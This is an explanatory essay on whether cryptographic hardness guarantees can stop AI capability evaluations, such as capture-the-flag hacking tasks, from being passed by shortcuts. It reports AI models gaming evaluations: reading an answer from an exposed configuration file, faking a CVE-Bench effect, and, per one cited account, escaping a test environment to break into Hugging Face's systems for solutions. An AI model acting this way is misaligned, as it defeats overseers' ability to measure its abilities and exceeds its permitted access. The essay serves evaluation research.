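# Hardness guarantees for AI capability evaluation tasks, and whether they can rule out shortcut solutions

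## Capability tasks, unintended solutions and the guarantee in question

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. AI companies and government institutes run such tests especially for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. If a model passes a hacking task without hacking, the pass is poor evidence that it can hack. Evaluators mostly deal with this by looking for unintended solutions and blocking the ones they find, but the ones they miss remain available. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have used a stronger tool, hardness guarantees, which are arguments that every way of solving a problem requires at least a stated amount of computation. These arguments usually rest on an assumption that many people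 have tested but nobody has proved. An evaluation designer might hope for a similar guarantee, but how realistic that is depends on what the tasks look like and what people infer from the results.

The decisions depend on thresholds that companies set in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as an attempt to find out whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a threshold that makes severe harm possible. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the large developers in this industry body have converged on two thresholds for hacking: whether a model gives people with little expertise significant help in carrying out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack on its own. Evaluators can't test either by having a model attack a real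 power company, so they build smaller tasks that stand in for real attacks.

### A capture-the-flag task from start to finish

In cyber evaluations, the usual stand-in is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise from human competitions. The solver must extract a secret string, the flag, from a target system. For an AI model, this is an agentic task, meaning the model works over many steps, with tools, inside a computer environment. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions and describes one in detail.

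The agent's instructions are a few lines long. They state the task, which is to capture the flag on a named server, and list the starting files. These files are the source code of a small website whose login asks for one-time passwords. The target is a separate machine running the same code, except that it contains the real flag and the agent's copy contains a dummy. The agent uses Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security software. It works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and adding that to its memory before issuing the next command. The site's source files contain a username and password, and the code that checks the one-time passwords is faulty. An agent that notices both weaknesses can get past the login and retrieve the flag.

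The remaining part is the verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt passes. In Cybench, it compares strings. The score is 1 if the agent submits the right flag or the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise. Most problems with unintended solutions arise because the verifier has no information about how the agent obtained the flag.

Zhang and colleagues also added a reference solution to every task, a script that solves it, and they run these scripts automatically to confirm that each task can still be solved. They measure difficulty by the time the first successful human team needed, taken from the competition records, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

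### What counts as an unintended solution

The intended solution of a task passes it by using the ability the designer wanted to measure. An unintended solution, or shortcut, passes without using that ability. In the login task, the intended solution is to read the code and exploit the faulty check. Finding a competitor's write-up online and copying the flag is a shortcut. Breaking in through another weakness that nobody had noticed would not be a shortcut, since the model would still have shown the ability, and perhaps more of it.

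Two government bodies have published different definitions of cheating by models in evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote in November 2025 that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, and solves it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". This definition doesn't require the model to break a rule. A background page from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, states that the evaluator's intent is what matters for validity, regardless of what the prompt forbade or what the model understood.

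*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses instead on the model's conduct. It defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that the model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI does not use the term to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

Most real cases fall under both definitions. But if the designers leave internet access on and write no rule against searching, a model that looks up the answer has cheated under CAISI's definition, because it has spoiled the measurement. Under AISI's definition, someone would first have to establish that searching was out of scope. If a model breaks the rules by attacking the machine that runs the test and gains nothing, AISI counts the attempt as cheating. CAISI's definition, read literally, requires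 a solved task, although CAISI reports failed attempts separately.

CAISI's wording is the useful one for a guarantee, because a rule in a prompt doesn't remove any route to the flag or make one harder. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that a score supports a claim about an ability only while that ability remains necessary for success. It points out that searching, caching or opening a file can be within the rules and still invalidate the measurement. AISI's wording is suited instead to studying how models behave when given limits.

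### Where a shortcut can lie

Some tasks have a mathematical core, a problem whose difficulty the designer is relying on, and the shortcut may lie in the mathematics. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, give a clean example on the way to their own design. They wanted a puzzle in which each attempt costs a full multiplication of two matrices, or square tables of numbers, which takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows and n columns. The solver chooses the tables, so the puzzle adds random noise to both of them before the multiplication, to stop anyone from preparing the product in advance. In an intermediate version the noise has low rank, meaning that each table of noise is the product of two thin strips only r numbers wide. A solver can then choose tables full of zeros. Nothing is left to multiply except the noise, and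 with strips that takes about n²r steps. If n is 10,000 and r is 100, the solver does roughly a hundredth of the intended work. No bug in any program is involved. (Their final design draws the proof from the intermediate steps of the calculation, and its security rests on a conjecture.)

Other shortcuts depend on what the verifier accepts. CVE-Bench is a set of tasks built on publicly catalogued software flaws. The agent has to show that its exploit works by causing a visible effect on the target, such as making the server stop responding, and the verifier checks for that effect. CAISI found models that caused the effect by other means, without using the flaw. Another example comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program that returned only empty answers passed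 38 percent of its airline tasks, more than an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the customers' requests were deliberately impossible, and doing nothing counted as handling them correctly.

Shortcuts can also come from the environment, meaning everything around the puzzle that the agent can read or reach. CAISI found that agents had come across the answer to a Cybench task in a configuration file that was accessible by accident. A harder puzzle would not have prevented this. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts an incident in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain solutions to the hacking tests they were taking. This case is hard to classify because the shortcut itself required considerable hacking. Answers that a model learned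 in training also belong in this category. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some capture-the-flag successes may come from published solutions in the training data.

A cryptographer's lower bound applies to the mathematical core of a task. Many hacking tasks have no such core, and where one exists, a bound on it does not rule out shortcuts that exploit a lenient verifier or a file left behind by mistake.

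### What a pass shows and what a failure shows

People infer from a pass that an agent has an ability, and from a failure that it lacks it. These inferences need different support. Zhu and colleagues require that a task be solvable "if and only if" the agent has the target ability, and separately that the grade match real success. "Only if" means that no agent without the ability can solve the task, which supports the inference from a pass. "If" means that every agent with the ability can solve it, which supports the inference from a failure. A lower bound on difficulty is an "only if" claim. A reference solution helps a little with the "if" by showing that the task is possible.

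Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a completed task "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities", while a failed one shows little, because better tools or further training might turn it into a pass. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a class of memory error) in one benchmark. After other researchers built better tooling around the same model, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart are right about failures, but their claim about passes is too strong as it stands, because a model may pass by using a shortcut. A pass establishes an ability only if the task cannot be passed without it, and that has to be shown separately.

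A lower bound on a task's difficulty does not help evaluators interpret a model's failure. If anything, failure on a harder task is less informative, because more capable models fail it too. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a chosen threshold. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will still fail 59 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so evaluators need 59 independent failures, with no successes, to exclude that rate with 95 percent confidence. The result applies only to the tools and prompts they used.

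Ideally, success on a task would be strong evidence that a model is dangerous, or failure would be strong evidence that it is safe. The LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that a model that fails existing tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. As a test where success would be alarming, the post suggests a randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would have $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory, and half would have AI mentors while the other half had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) makes a similar distinction between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test for a skill whose absence holds attackers back. A model that lacks the skill counts as low-risk, and one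 that has it goes on to further tests or gets precautionary safeguards. In a threat simulation, evaluators estimate the danger more directly by playing through a substantial part of an attack.

Shortcuts do the most harm when a pass is treated as a warning. A shortcut in a bottleneck test will probably lead to a false alarm and another round of testing. A company that would withhold a model because it passed needs to know that the pass was genuine. A failure is still informative when a task has a shortcut. If anything, it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the model failed even with an easier route available.

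### The guarantee in plain form

An evaluator would like to guarantee that any solver that passes with probability at least p must use at least an amount c of resources or have an ability A. This is ambitious because "any solver" includes programs nobody has written and tricks nobody has thought of, which checking for known shortcuts cannot cover.

A lower bound is a statement of this form about cost alone. Take a flag of four random digits and a verifier that allows unlimited guesses. There are 10,000 possible flags, so a solver that makes k different guesses hits the right one with probability k/10,000, and no cleverness in choosing the guesses improves on that. To pass half the time it needs 5,000 of them. This is a complete proof, but it has a condition: the solver learns nothing about the flag except that its earlier guesses were wrong. Put a copy of the flag in a readable file and the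 proof is as valid as ever, and useless. (Models do guess. CAISI saw every model it examined try this on at least one Cybench task, without a single success.)

Difficulty usually varies between instances of a problem, so a designer has to know which instances a bound covers. Worst-case hardness means only that every efficient method fails on some instances, while average-case hardness means that every efficient method fails on a noticeable share of instances drawn at random. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes a method that takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. For n = 50, that is 2,500 steps on every input but one, and about a million billion on the last. The method still averages about 2,501 steps, because the slow input is one of about a million billion and adds only about one step to the average. A designer who draws puzzles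 at random from such a problem will almost always get easy ones, even if the problem has been proved hard in the worst case.

A plain average can also depend heavily on the type of machine. Simulating the method on a different type can square its running times, which in that example would raise the average to roughly 2ⁿ even though only one input is slow. Complexity theorists therefore prefer Leonid Levin's definition, under which a method is efficient on average if the probability that it runs for more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ, for some constant c above zero (here an exponent, unrelated to the cost in the guarantee). This definition allows long runs, provided they become rarer as they get longer.

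Evaluation tasks need average-case hardness, because the designer wants to draw a fresh instance and be confident that it is hard. Average-case hardness is stronger than worst-case hardness because it implies worst-case hardness but is not implied by it, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) notes. For some problems, researchers have derived average-case hardness from worst-case hardness with a reduction, a proof that any solver of one problem can be converted into a solver of another.

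The hash puzzle used in Bitcoin is a simple example of average-case hardness. The verifier issues a random challenge, and the solver must find a string that, when joined to the challenge and put through a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure with unpredictable output), gives a result beginning with t zero bits. If the hash function behaves like a truly random one, no method beats trying strings one after another. With t = 20, a solver that wants to succeed half the time needs at least half a million tries on practically every challenge, while checking an answer takes one hash computation. Komargodski and colleagues define the hardness of their matrix puzzle similarly, requiring that no rival method with essentially the same running time convince the verifier noticeably more often than the honest method does.

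These definitions don't mention skill. Cryptographers count steps, and for their purposes two programs with the same budget and success rate are equivalent. Evaluators want to know about skill and grade their tasks accordingly. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, expert-level cyber tasks typically call for ten or more years of experience, and apprentice-level tasks call for less than one. These grades, like Cybench's solving times, record what people have needed so far, not the minimum a task requires. The first team to solve Cybench's hardest task took almost 25 hours, but that doesn't rule out a five-minute solution.

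Suppose a task has a lower bound, c, on the computation needed to solve it, and a model passes by more than luck. If the model had more than c available, it may simply have done the required computation. If it had less, either it used a method that the proof doesn't cover, or the assumption beneath the proof is false and the model has found a better method than anyone knew of. The second possibility would be remarkable, but it is very different from the ordinary claim that a model can break into a server. To infer ability A from the bound, the designer also needs a method that takes less computation and is available only to solvers that have A, while every other method takes at least c. Cryptographers routinely build methods like this that require a secret key. A key is a string of bits, which a proof can handle, but experience at finding faults in other people's code has no comparable definition,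 so the "A" in the guarantee has to come from somewhere other than the proof.

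## Reductions and the assumptions beneath them

Nobody can examine every program that might solve a task, so cryptographers argue for hardness indirectly, with a reduction. The proof builds a program that would use any solver for the task to solve an older problem, one that many capable people have tried and failed to solve.

### Turning one solver into another

Consider a task that uses powers and remainders. The designer fixes a large prime number p and a base g, draws a secret exponent s at random, and hands over the remainder that gˢ leaves after division by p. Computing this remainder is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Recovering s from it is the discrete logarithm problem, and for well-chosen primes of that size nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers. (A large quantum computer could do it.)

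If someone had a fast solver that worked on 1 percent of these random instances, the reduction would make the rest easier to solve too. Given any remainder h with an unknown exponent x, one can choose a random number r and multiply h by gʳ. The result is the remainder for the exponent x + r. Because r is random, this new instance looks exactly like a fresh one from the task. If the solver answers it, subtracting r gives x.

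Let p = 17, g = 3, h = 13 and r = 5. Divided by 17, 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5, and 13 × 5 = 65 leaves 14. The solver returns 9, because 3⁹ leaves 14. Subtracting r gives 9 − 5 = 4, which is correct because 3⁴ = 81 leaves 13.

When the solver fails, the reduction picks another r and tries again. It can check each answer by computing the power, and it needs about 100 tries on average. A solver that works on 1 percent of random instances therefore gives a method that works on every instance, using about 100 times the computation of a single attempt. If we assume that any method that handles every instance needs at least a million computer-years on the worst one, then the solver must need at least about 10,000 computer-years per attempt.

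The conversion has to run from the old problem to the new task, and it is easy to get this backwards. If the reference solution to a hacking task factors a large number, the designer knows that factoring is enough to get the flag, but not that it is necessary. For a guarantee, the designer would have to prove that any solver, however it works, can be used to factor.

### Security games and loss

Cryptographers limit what "any solver" means by defining a security game, a formal contest between a challenger who runs the system and an adversary who tries to break it. The rules specify what the adversary sees, what it may ask, how long it has and what counts as a win. In the powers task, the challenger draws s and sends the remainder, and the adversary wins by returning s in time. The proof applies only to adversaries that follow these rules, so it does not cover an agent that finds s in a log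 file.

The reduction also has to simulate the challenger convincingly under these rules, answering every question the adversary may ask without access to the secret it is trying to find. This is trivial when the puzzle is a single message. If the adversary may create accounts and log in to them, the reduction has to simulate those interactions too, and it often has to guess what the adversary will do.

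Each guess a reduction makes weakens the result. Take a game with 2³⁰ accounts, about a billion, in which the adversary wins by breaking into any one of them. The reduction can hide its hard instance in only one account, chosen at random, and it works only if the adversary breaks into that one. An adversary that wins with probability ε therefore gives a solver for the hard problem that succeeds with probability ε/2³⁰. If we assume that no program with the available budget solves the hard problem with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, then ε is at most 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly one in a million billion.

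The designer has certified only that no adversary wins with probability above 2⁻⁵⁰. An adversary that wins with probability 2⁻⁶⁰ could exist without contradicting the assumption. This hardly matters for an evaluation, where one-in-a-million odds of a lucky pass would be low enough. But the reduction loses the same factor of 2³⁰ whatever the starting point. If the assumption caps success at 2⁻⁴⁰, the certified limit is 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and a cap of 2⁻³⁰ certifies nothing. The usual remedy is to use a larger instance of the hard problem, which has a smaller cap.

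### Why one fixed task has no lower bound

For any single task, there is a one-line program that prints the answer almost instantly. A hardness guarantee is supposed to cover programs nobody has written, so this one counts even if nobody has written it. The case is also realistic, because a model that has memorized a published solution behaves much like such a program.

Guarantees therefore apply to families of instances from which the designer draws at random. If each instance depends on 128 random bits, storing every answer would take about 3 × 10³⁸ entries, so a program has to do some computation instead. This protection lasts only while the instances are fresh. If an evaluator draws one instance and reuses it for every model over two years, the task is fixed again and its answer can be stored.

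### From worst-case to average-case hardness

Tasks with automatic verifiers belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, where "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether the two classes are the same. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. The problem was still open when the post appeared on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

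Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not give evaluators what they need, because it concerns only the worst case. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers work well on all the problems people care about. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds. He described them through a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting problems that Gauss can't solve but whose answers the teacher can reveal. An evaluation designer is in much the same position.

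| World | What is true there | What a task designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Problems that are quick to check are also quick to solve | Nothing: a task with a fast verifier has a fast solver |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | Draw random instances, which nearly always turn out easy |
| Pessiland | Random instances are hard, but nobody can make one together with its answer | Set hard tasks without knowing how to solve them |
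| Minicrypt | Some functions are quick to compute and hard to reverse | Choose the answer first and compute the puzzle from it |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible as well | Also build puzzles that are easy for anyone with a secret key |

A proof of P ≠ NP would, on its own, rule out only Algorithmica. A task designer needs at least Minicrypt, where one can build a hard problem from a known answer, as makers of planted instances do. Most cryptographers believe we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it.

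The disguise in the powers task gets from the worst case to the average case, but only within a single choice of p and g. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a much more far-reaching reduction for lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, described by arrows that lead from point to point. The shortest step between two points is easy to see in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find a step even close to the shortest when the given arrows are long and nearly parallel.

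Ajtai connected this problem to a puzzle that a designer can generate at random. The solver gets many lists of random numbers and has to choose a small whole number to multiply each list by. These multipliers can't all be zero, and the multiplied lists must add up to a list whose entries are all divisible by a given number q. With q = 7 and the lists (3, 1), (5, 4) and (6, 2), multiplying each list by 1 and adding them gives (14, 7), and both entries are divisible by 7. Real instances have hundreds of numbers in each list.

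The reduction can start from any lattice, including the hardest. It takes many small random offsets, wide enough to blur the grid, and records where each one falls within a cell of the lattice. Once rounded, these positions look like the random lists of a fresh puzzle, so the solver returns small multiples for them. Applying the same multiples to the offsets and the rounding errors produces a step between lattice points, which is short because the offsets, errors and multiples are all small. Repeating the procedure with the shorter steps shortens the result further, until it exceeds the shortest possible length by at most a factor that is a fixed power of the dimension. Anyone who could solve a noticeable share of the random puzzles could therefore find fairly short steps in every lattice.

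This is about as strong as evidence for average-case hardness gets, since a designer no longer has to worry that the random draw favors easy cases. It still depends on the assumption that some lattices are hard. The approximate problem is probably not NP-hard, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove this assumption.

### Why nearly all guarantees are conditional

If P = NP, every task with a fast verifier has a fast solver. An unconditional proof that no fast solver exists for such a task would therefore prove P ≠ NP. A designer can avoid this obstacle when the rules restrict the solver so severely that a counting argument is enough, as with a random four-digit flag and a limited number of guesses. In almost every other case, the designer has to rely on an unproven assumption.

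In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended relying on unproven assumptions. He conceded that some, such as the unique games conjecture and the strong exponential-time hypothesis, were strong and uncertain, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. In October 2026, the first was proved and the second was disproved. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that a proof of the unique games conjecture was among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6. Results that had depended on the conjecture became theorems.

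The exponential-time hypothesis, by contrast, has been refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks very slowly towards zero, which refutes both the hypothesis and its strong version. Anthropic published its own proof, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one.

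Researchers had derived many other lower bounds from the hypothesis, including one on finding k mutual friends among n people. These bounds may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them. Anyone who had used it to guarantee that a puzzle was hard would have lost that guarantee in October, even if no one had solved the puzzle. The loss would have been partly theoretical, because a very slow improvement for large n reveals little about puzzles of a particular size.

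Loss in reductions limited the damage. The new algorithm does not help with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Suppose 50 cities became 2,500 variables and an algorithm solved 3-SAT with N variables in 2^(N/10) steps. Finding the tour this way would take 2²⁵⁰ steps, while the best direct method takes roughly 2⁵⁰.

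Cryptographic assumptions have held up better so far. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, June 2026) described a world in which AI supplies most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is less sure that this will last. He wrote in *Every call* (2026) that it would be astonishing luck if every current cryptographic protocol survived the arrival of superhuman AI mathematicians unscathed. He knew that the AI labs would soon release a major advance in theoretical code-breaking that posed no imminent danger to systems in use, but he had heard only rumors of more serious breaks. A designer who relies on a hardness assumption should probably record the date on which it was last known to be sound.

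### VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound without assumptions

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Neither proof relies on unproved assumptions, and both come with computer-checked versions.

The result concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, you choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the products for all such choices. The determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) calculates that the three-by-three table containing 1 to 9 has determinant 0 and permanent 450. For large tables, the minus signs allow cancellations that make the determinant quick to compute. The new theorem shows that computing the permanent using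 only addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

The theorem does not turn large random permanents into tasks with a guaranteed minimum amount of computation, mainly because it covers only computations restricted to addition and multiplication. A real program can also inspect individual bits, compare numbers and branch on the outcome. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow warns that algebraic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications, could be much weaker than ordinary ones. He points out that random testing can quickly decide whether an algebraic circuit ever gives a nonzero result, while the corresponding question for circuits of ANDs and ORs is as hard as anything in NP. The theorem therefore does not rule out that an AI agent with a computer could compute the permanent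 quickly using a program that works on bits.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, since it applies only to circuits that compute the permanent correctly for every table. This limitation is the easier one to address. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that a program that computes the permanent for nearly all random tables, in a suitable system of remainders, can be converted into one that computes it for all of them, using a trick similar to the disguise in the powers task. But this conversion only carries existing worst-case hardness over to random tables, and the theorem doesn't establish any worst-case hardness for ordinary programs.

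The bound is also small at practical sizes. Anthropic's version is 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), up to an unspecified constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a table with 256 rows would need at least 65,536 operations, which is the number of entries in it. The bound would not reach n³ until the table had 134 million rows. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations, so the true minimum may be far higher, but only the proven bound can support a guarantee. A designer would also have trouble marking the answers, because nobody knows a quick way to compute a large permanent or to check one without help.

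The theorem only slightly changed expectations about P versus NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96. He would not guess when a proof might come, but thought it could be soon. Fortnow still considered a proof far out of reach for both people and machines.

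### CAPTCHA and the "hard AI problem"

These bounds all concern computation, but evaluators want to learn about abilities. The best-known attempt to build a reduction around an ability is the CAPTCHA, the test websites use to block automated programs. One early motive was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, which became a contest between automated voting programs. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

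In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave a cryptographic foundation to tests designed so that people pass and programs fail. They began by admitting that nobody can prove programs will fail such a test, since the human brain is, in effect, a program that passes it. Likewise, if an expert can finish a capability evaluation task in an afternoon, no valid lower bound on the computation it requires can exceed what a brain performs in that time.

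"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" assumes that a particular problem is hard, as cryptographers do. It defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a correct answer for each, such that some share of people can answer most of them. The problem counts as hard if no current program reaches a stated success rate within a stated time and the AI community agrees that writing one would be difficult. A test is a CAPTCHA if most people pass it and there is a reduction that converts any program passing more than a set fraction of the time into a solution to the hard AI problem. Yahoo's version showed a distorted word, and the underlying problem was recovering words from randomly distorted images.

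Von Ahn and colleagues also required the test's code to be public, with only the fresh randomness in each test hidden from the solver. A test that draws on a secret book of English paragraphs does not qualify, even if it works, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI. Many capability evaluations do not meet this requirement because they depend on keeping their questions private.

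The scheme was attractive because somebody would gain either way. If the test holds, websites can tell people from programs, and if a program breaks it, someone has solved a useful problem in AI. Breaking an encryption scheme usually brings no comparable benefit, as von Ahn and colleagues observed, because fast factoring is useful mostly for breaking codes.

Von Ahn and colleagues knew that the foundation of CAPTCHAs was temporary. Many AI researchers already expected that programs would eventually solve every hard AI problem. A cryptographer who fears that 1,024-bit numbers have become too easy to factor can move to 2,048 bits, but an image problem has no such setting. Most of the puzzles surveyed in *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (Ali, Caprolu and Di Pietro, 2020) differ from CAPTCHAs in this respect, because the issuer can make them harder as computers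 improve. As a substitute, von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating the test. If the best program passes 10 percent of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to 1 percent. Repetition helps only while people do better than programs.

*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how generative models broke text CAPTCHAs and deep learning then defeated the ones that ask what an image shows. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile now look for suspicious behavior instead of posing problems that computers can't solve.

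The reductions still hold even though the assumption failed. Any program that passes a distorted-word test can read words distorted in that way, although that ability is no longer rare. This is encouraging for evaluators, because the reduction is what links a pass to an ability. But the ability had to be specified precisely. Von Ahn and colleagues could define a distribution of images and distortions, and a computer could generate instances with known answers. Nobody has a definition like that for the ability to break into an unfamiliar network.

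### aCAPTCHA, the test in reverse

Some websites now want to admit AI agents and keep people out. Xu and colleagues propose a test for this, aCAPTCHA, which relies on people reading and typing far more slowly than models. The solver must answer questions about three linked stories by sending requests to a web server, within a time limit for each.

The test is defined as a security game. The verifier draws a fresh challenge and sets the time limit, the solver receives the challenge through the web interface, and the verifier accepts only a correct answer that arrives in time. An agent is defined here by its ability to act, reason and remember within that limit. The test is secure if every solver that lacks at least one of these three abilities wins with probability at most ε.

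The lower bound on human response time comes from cognitive science. Xu and colleagues use a reading speed of 238 words a minute, or about 5 tokens a second (a token is the unit of text that models process, about three-quarters of a word). A decision takes at least 0.35 seconds, and typing runs at about 0.9 tokens a second. For a 600-token story and a 3-token answer, a person would need 120 seconds to read, 0.35 to decide and just over 3 to type, or about two minutes in all. A model reads the story in under a second and writes each token in 20 to 50 milliseconds. A 10-second limit would separate the two comfortably, and human reading speed is unlikely to improve much. The two-minute estimate assumes that the person reads the whole story. Someone who could spot the relevant sentence would need less time, so the designers scatter the information and make later stories depend on earlier ones.

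The claim about simple scripts is much weaker. Xu and colleagues assume that any solver lacking one of the three abilities will solve a challenge with probability at most ε, then prove that such a solver wins the game with probability at most ε. Their reduction passes the challenge to the adversary and forwards its answer. It does not convert one problem into another, so the theorem practically restates the assumption and is only as credible. In the powers task, by contrast, the assumption concerned a problem that mathematicians had studied for decades for reasons of their own.

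The stories also come from a corpus the designers generate in advance, and each session draws a set of stories and one question for each part. Where sessions reuse stored material, a script that had the corpus and its answers could pass without reasoning, as could a program with the secret book. Xu and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier tests meant to admit only agents. Several require hash computations or proof-of-work under a time limit, which a ten-line script can do.

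## Planted instances and puzzles drawn from NP-hard problems

Drawing a fresh puzzle for every attempt keeps solvers from memorizing the answers. But a random puzzle may have no solution, and if the puzzle is hard, the designer can't easily find out whether it has one. To avoid this, the designer can pick a solution first and then draw only constraints that agree with it. The result is called a planted instance, a random-looking problem whose solution the designer already knows. But because the constraints were chosen to fit that solution, a solver may be able to work backwards from them to find it.

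### How naive planting leaks

A 3-SAT formula consists of conditions, called clauses, on n variables. Each clause has three parts, called literals, as in "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". To plant a solution, the designer sets each variable to true or false by a coin toss, draws clauses at random, and discards those that this hidden assignment violates.

Discarding the clauses that the hidden assignment violates leaves a statistical trace of that assignment. Each of a clause's three literals either agrees with the assignment or doesn't, which makes eight patterns, and the designer discards only the one in which no literal agrees. Any given literal agrees in four of the remaining seven, so a variable that is true in the hidden assignment appears as "x is true" 4/7 of the time, or about 57 percent, instead of half.

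A solver can exploit the bias by majority vote, setting each variable to the value that makes more of its literals true. With 1,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, there are 300,000 literals, so each variable appears about 300 times. On average, 171 of these appearances agree with the hidden value and 129 don't. The number that agree typically varies by about 9 in either direction, and it would have to fall more than 21 below average for the majority to be wrong. A single pass through the clauses therefore sets all but about seven of the variables correctly.

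The vote is less reliable when there are fewer clauses. If a variable appears 13 times, which corresponds to slightly more than four clauses per variable, the vote gives it the right value about 70 percent of the time, still a much better starting guess than a random one. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that majority voting solves naively planted formulas in time proportional to their length. Local search, which improves a guess one step at a time, usually solves them too.

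The leak also undermines any guarantee based on the average-case hardness of random 3-SAT. That assumption concerns formulas drawn without regard to a solution, and planting a solution changes the distribution. A designer who plants solutions needs a separate argument that the planted formulas are hard, or that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random ones.

### Quiet planting

For some puzzles, the obvious way of planting a solution leaves almost no trace. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) showed this for graph coloring, in which the solver gives each node of a network one of a fixed number of colors so that no two linked nodes share a color. To plant a solution, the designer colors the nodes at random and then adds links only between nodes of different colors. Up to a certain density of links, the resulting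 networks have the same properties as random ones, apart from the extra solution. Krzakala and Zdeborová call this quiet planting. In their test on networks of 100,000 nodes with five colors, a local search program made the same progress on planted networks as on random ones.

Planting also lets a designer use densities at which random networks no longer have any solution. Krzakala and Zdeborová tried several of the best algorithms of the time on planted networks in this range, and none found a coloring in reasonable time. The hard range ends when the average number of links per node passes (q − 1)², where q is the number of colors. Above that, belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each node's color probabilities from those of its neighbors, finds the planted solution unaided. The limit is 16 links per node for five colors and 4 for three. Planted three-coloring is easy at every density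 because the planted solution also first becomes distinct from the mass of other solutions at 4 links per node.

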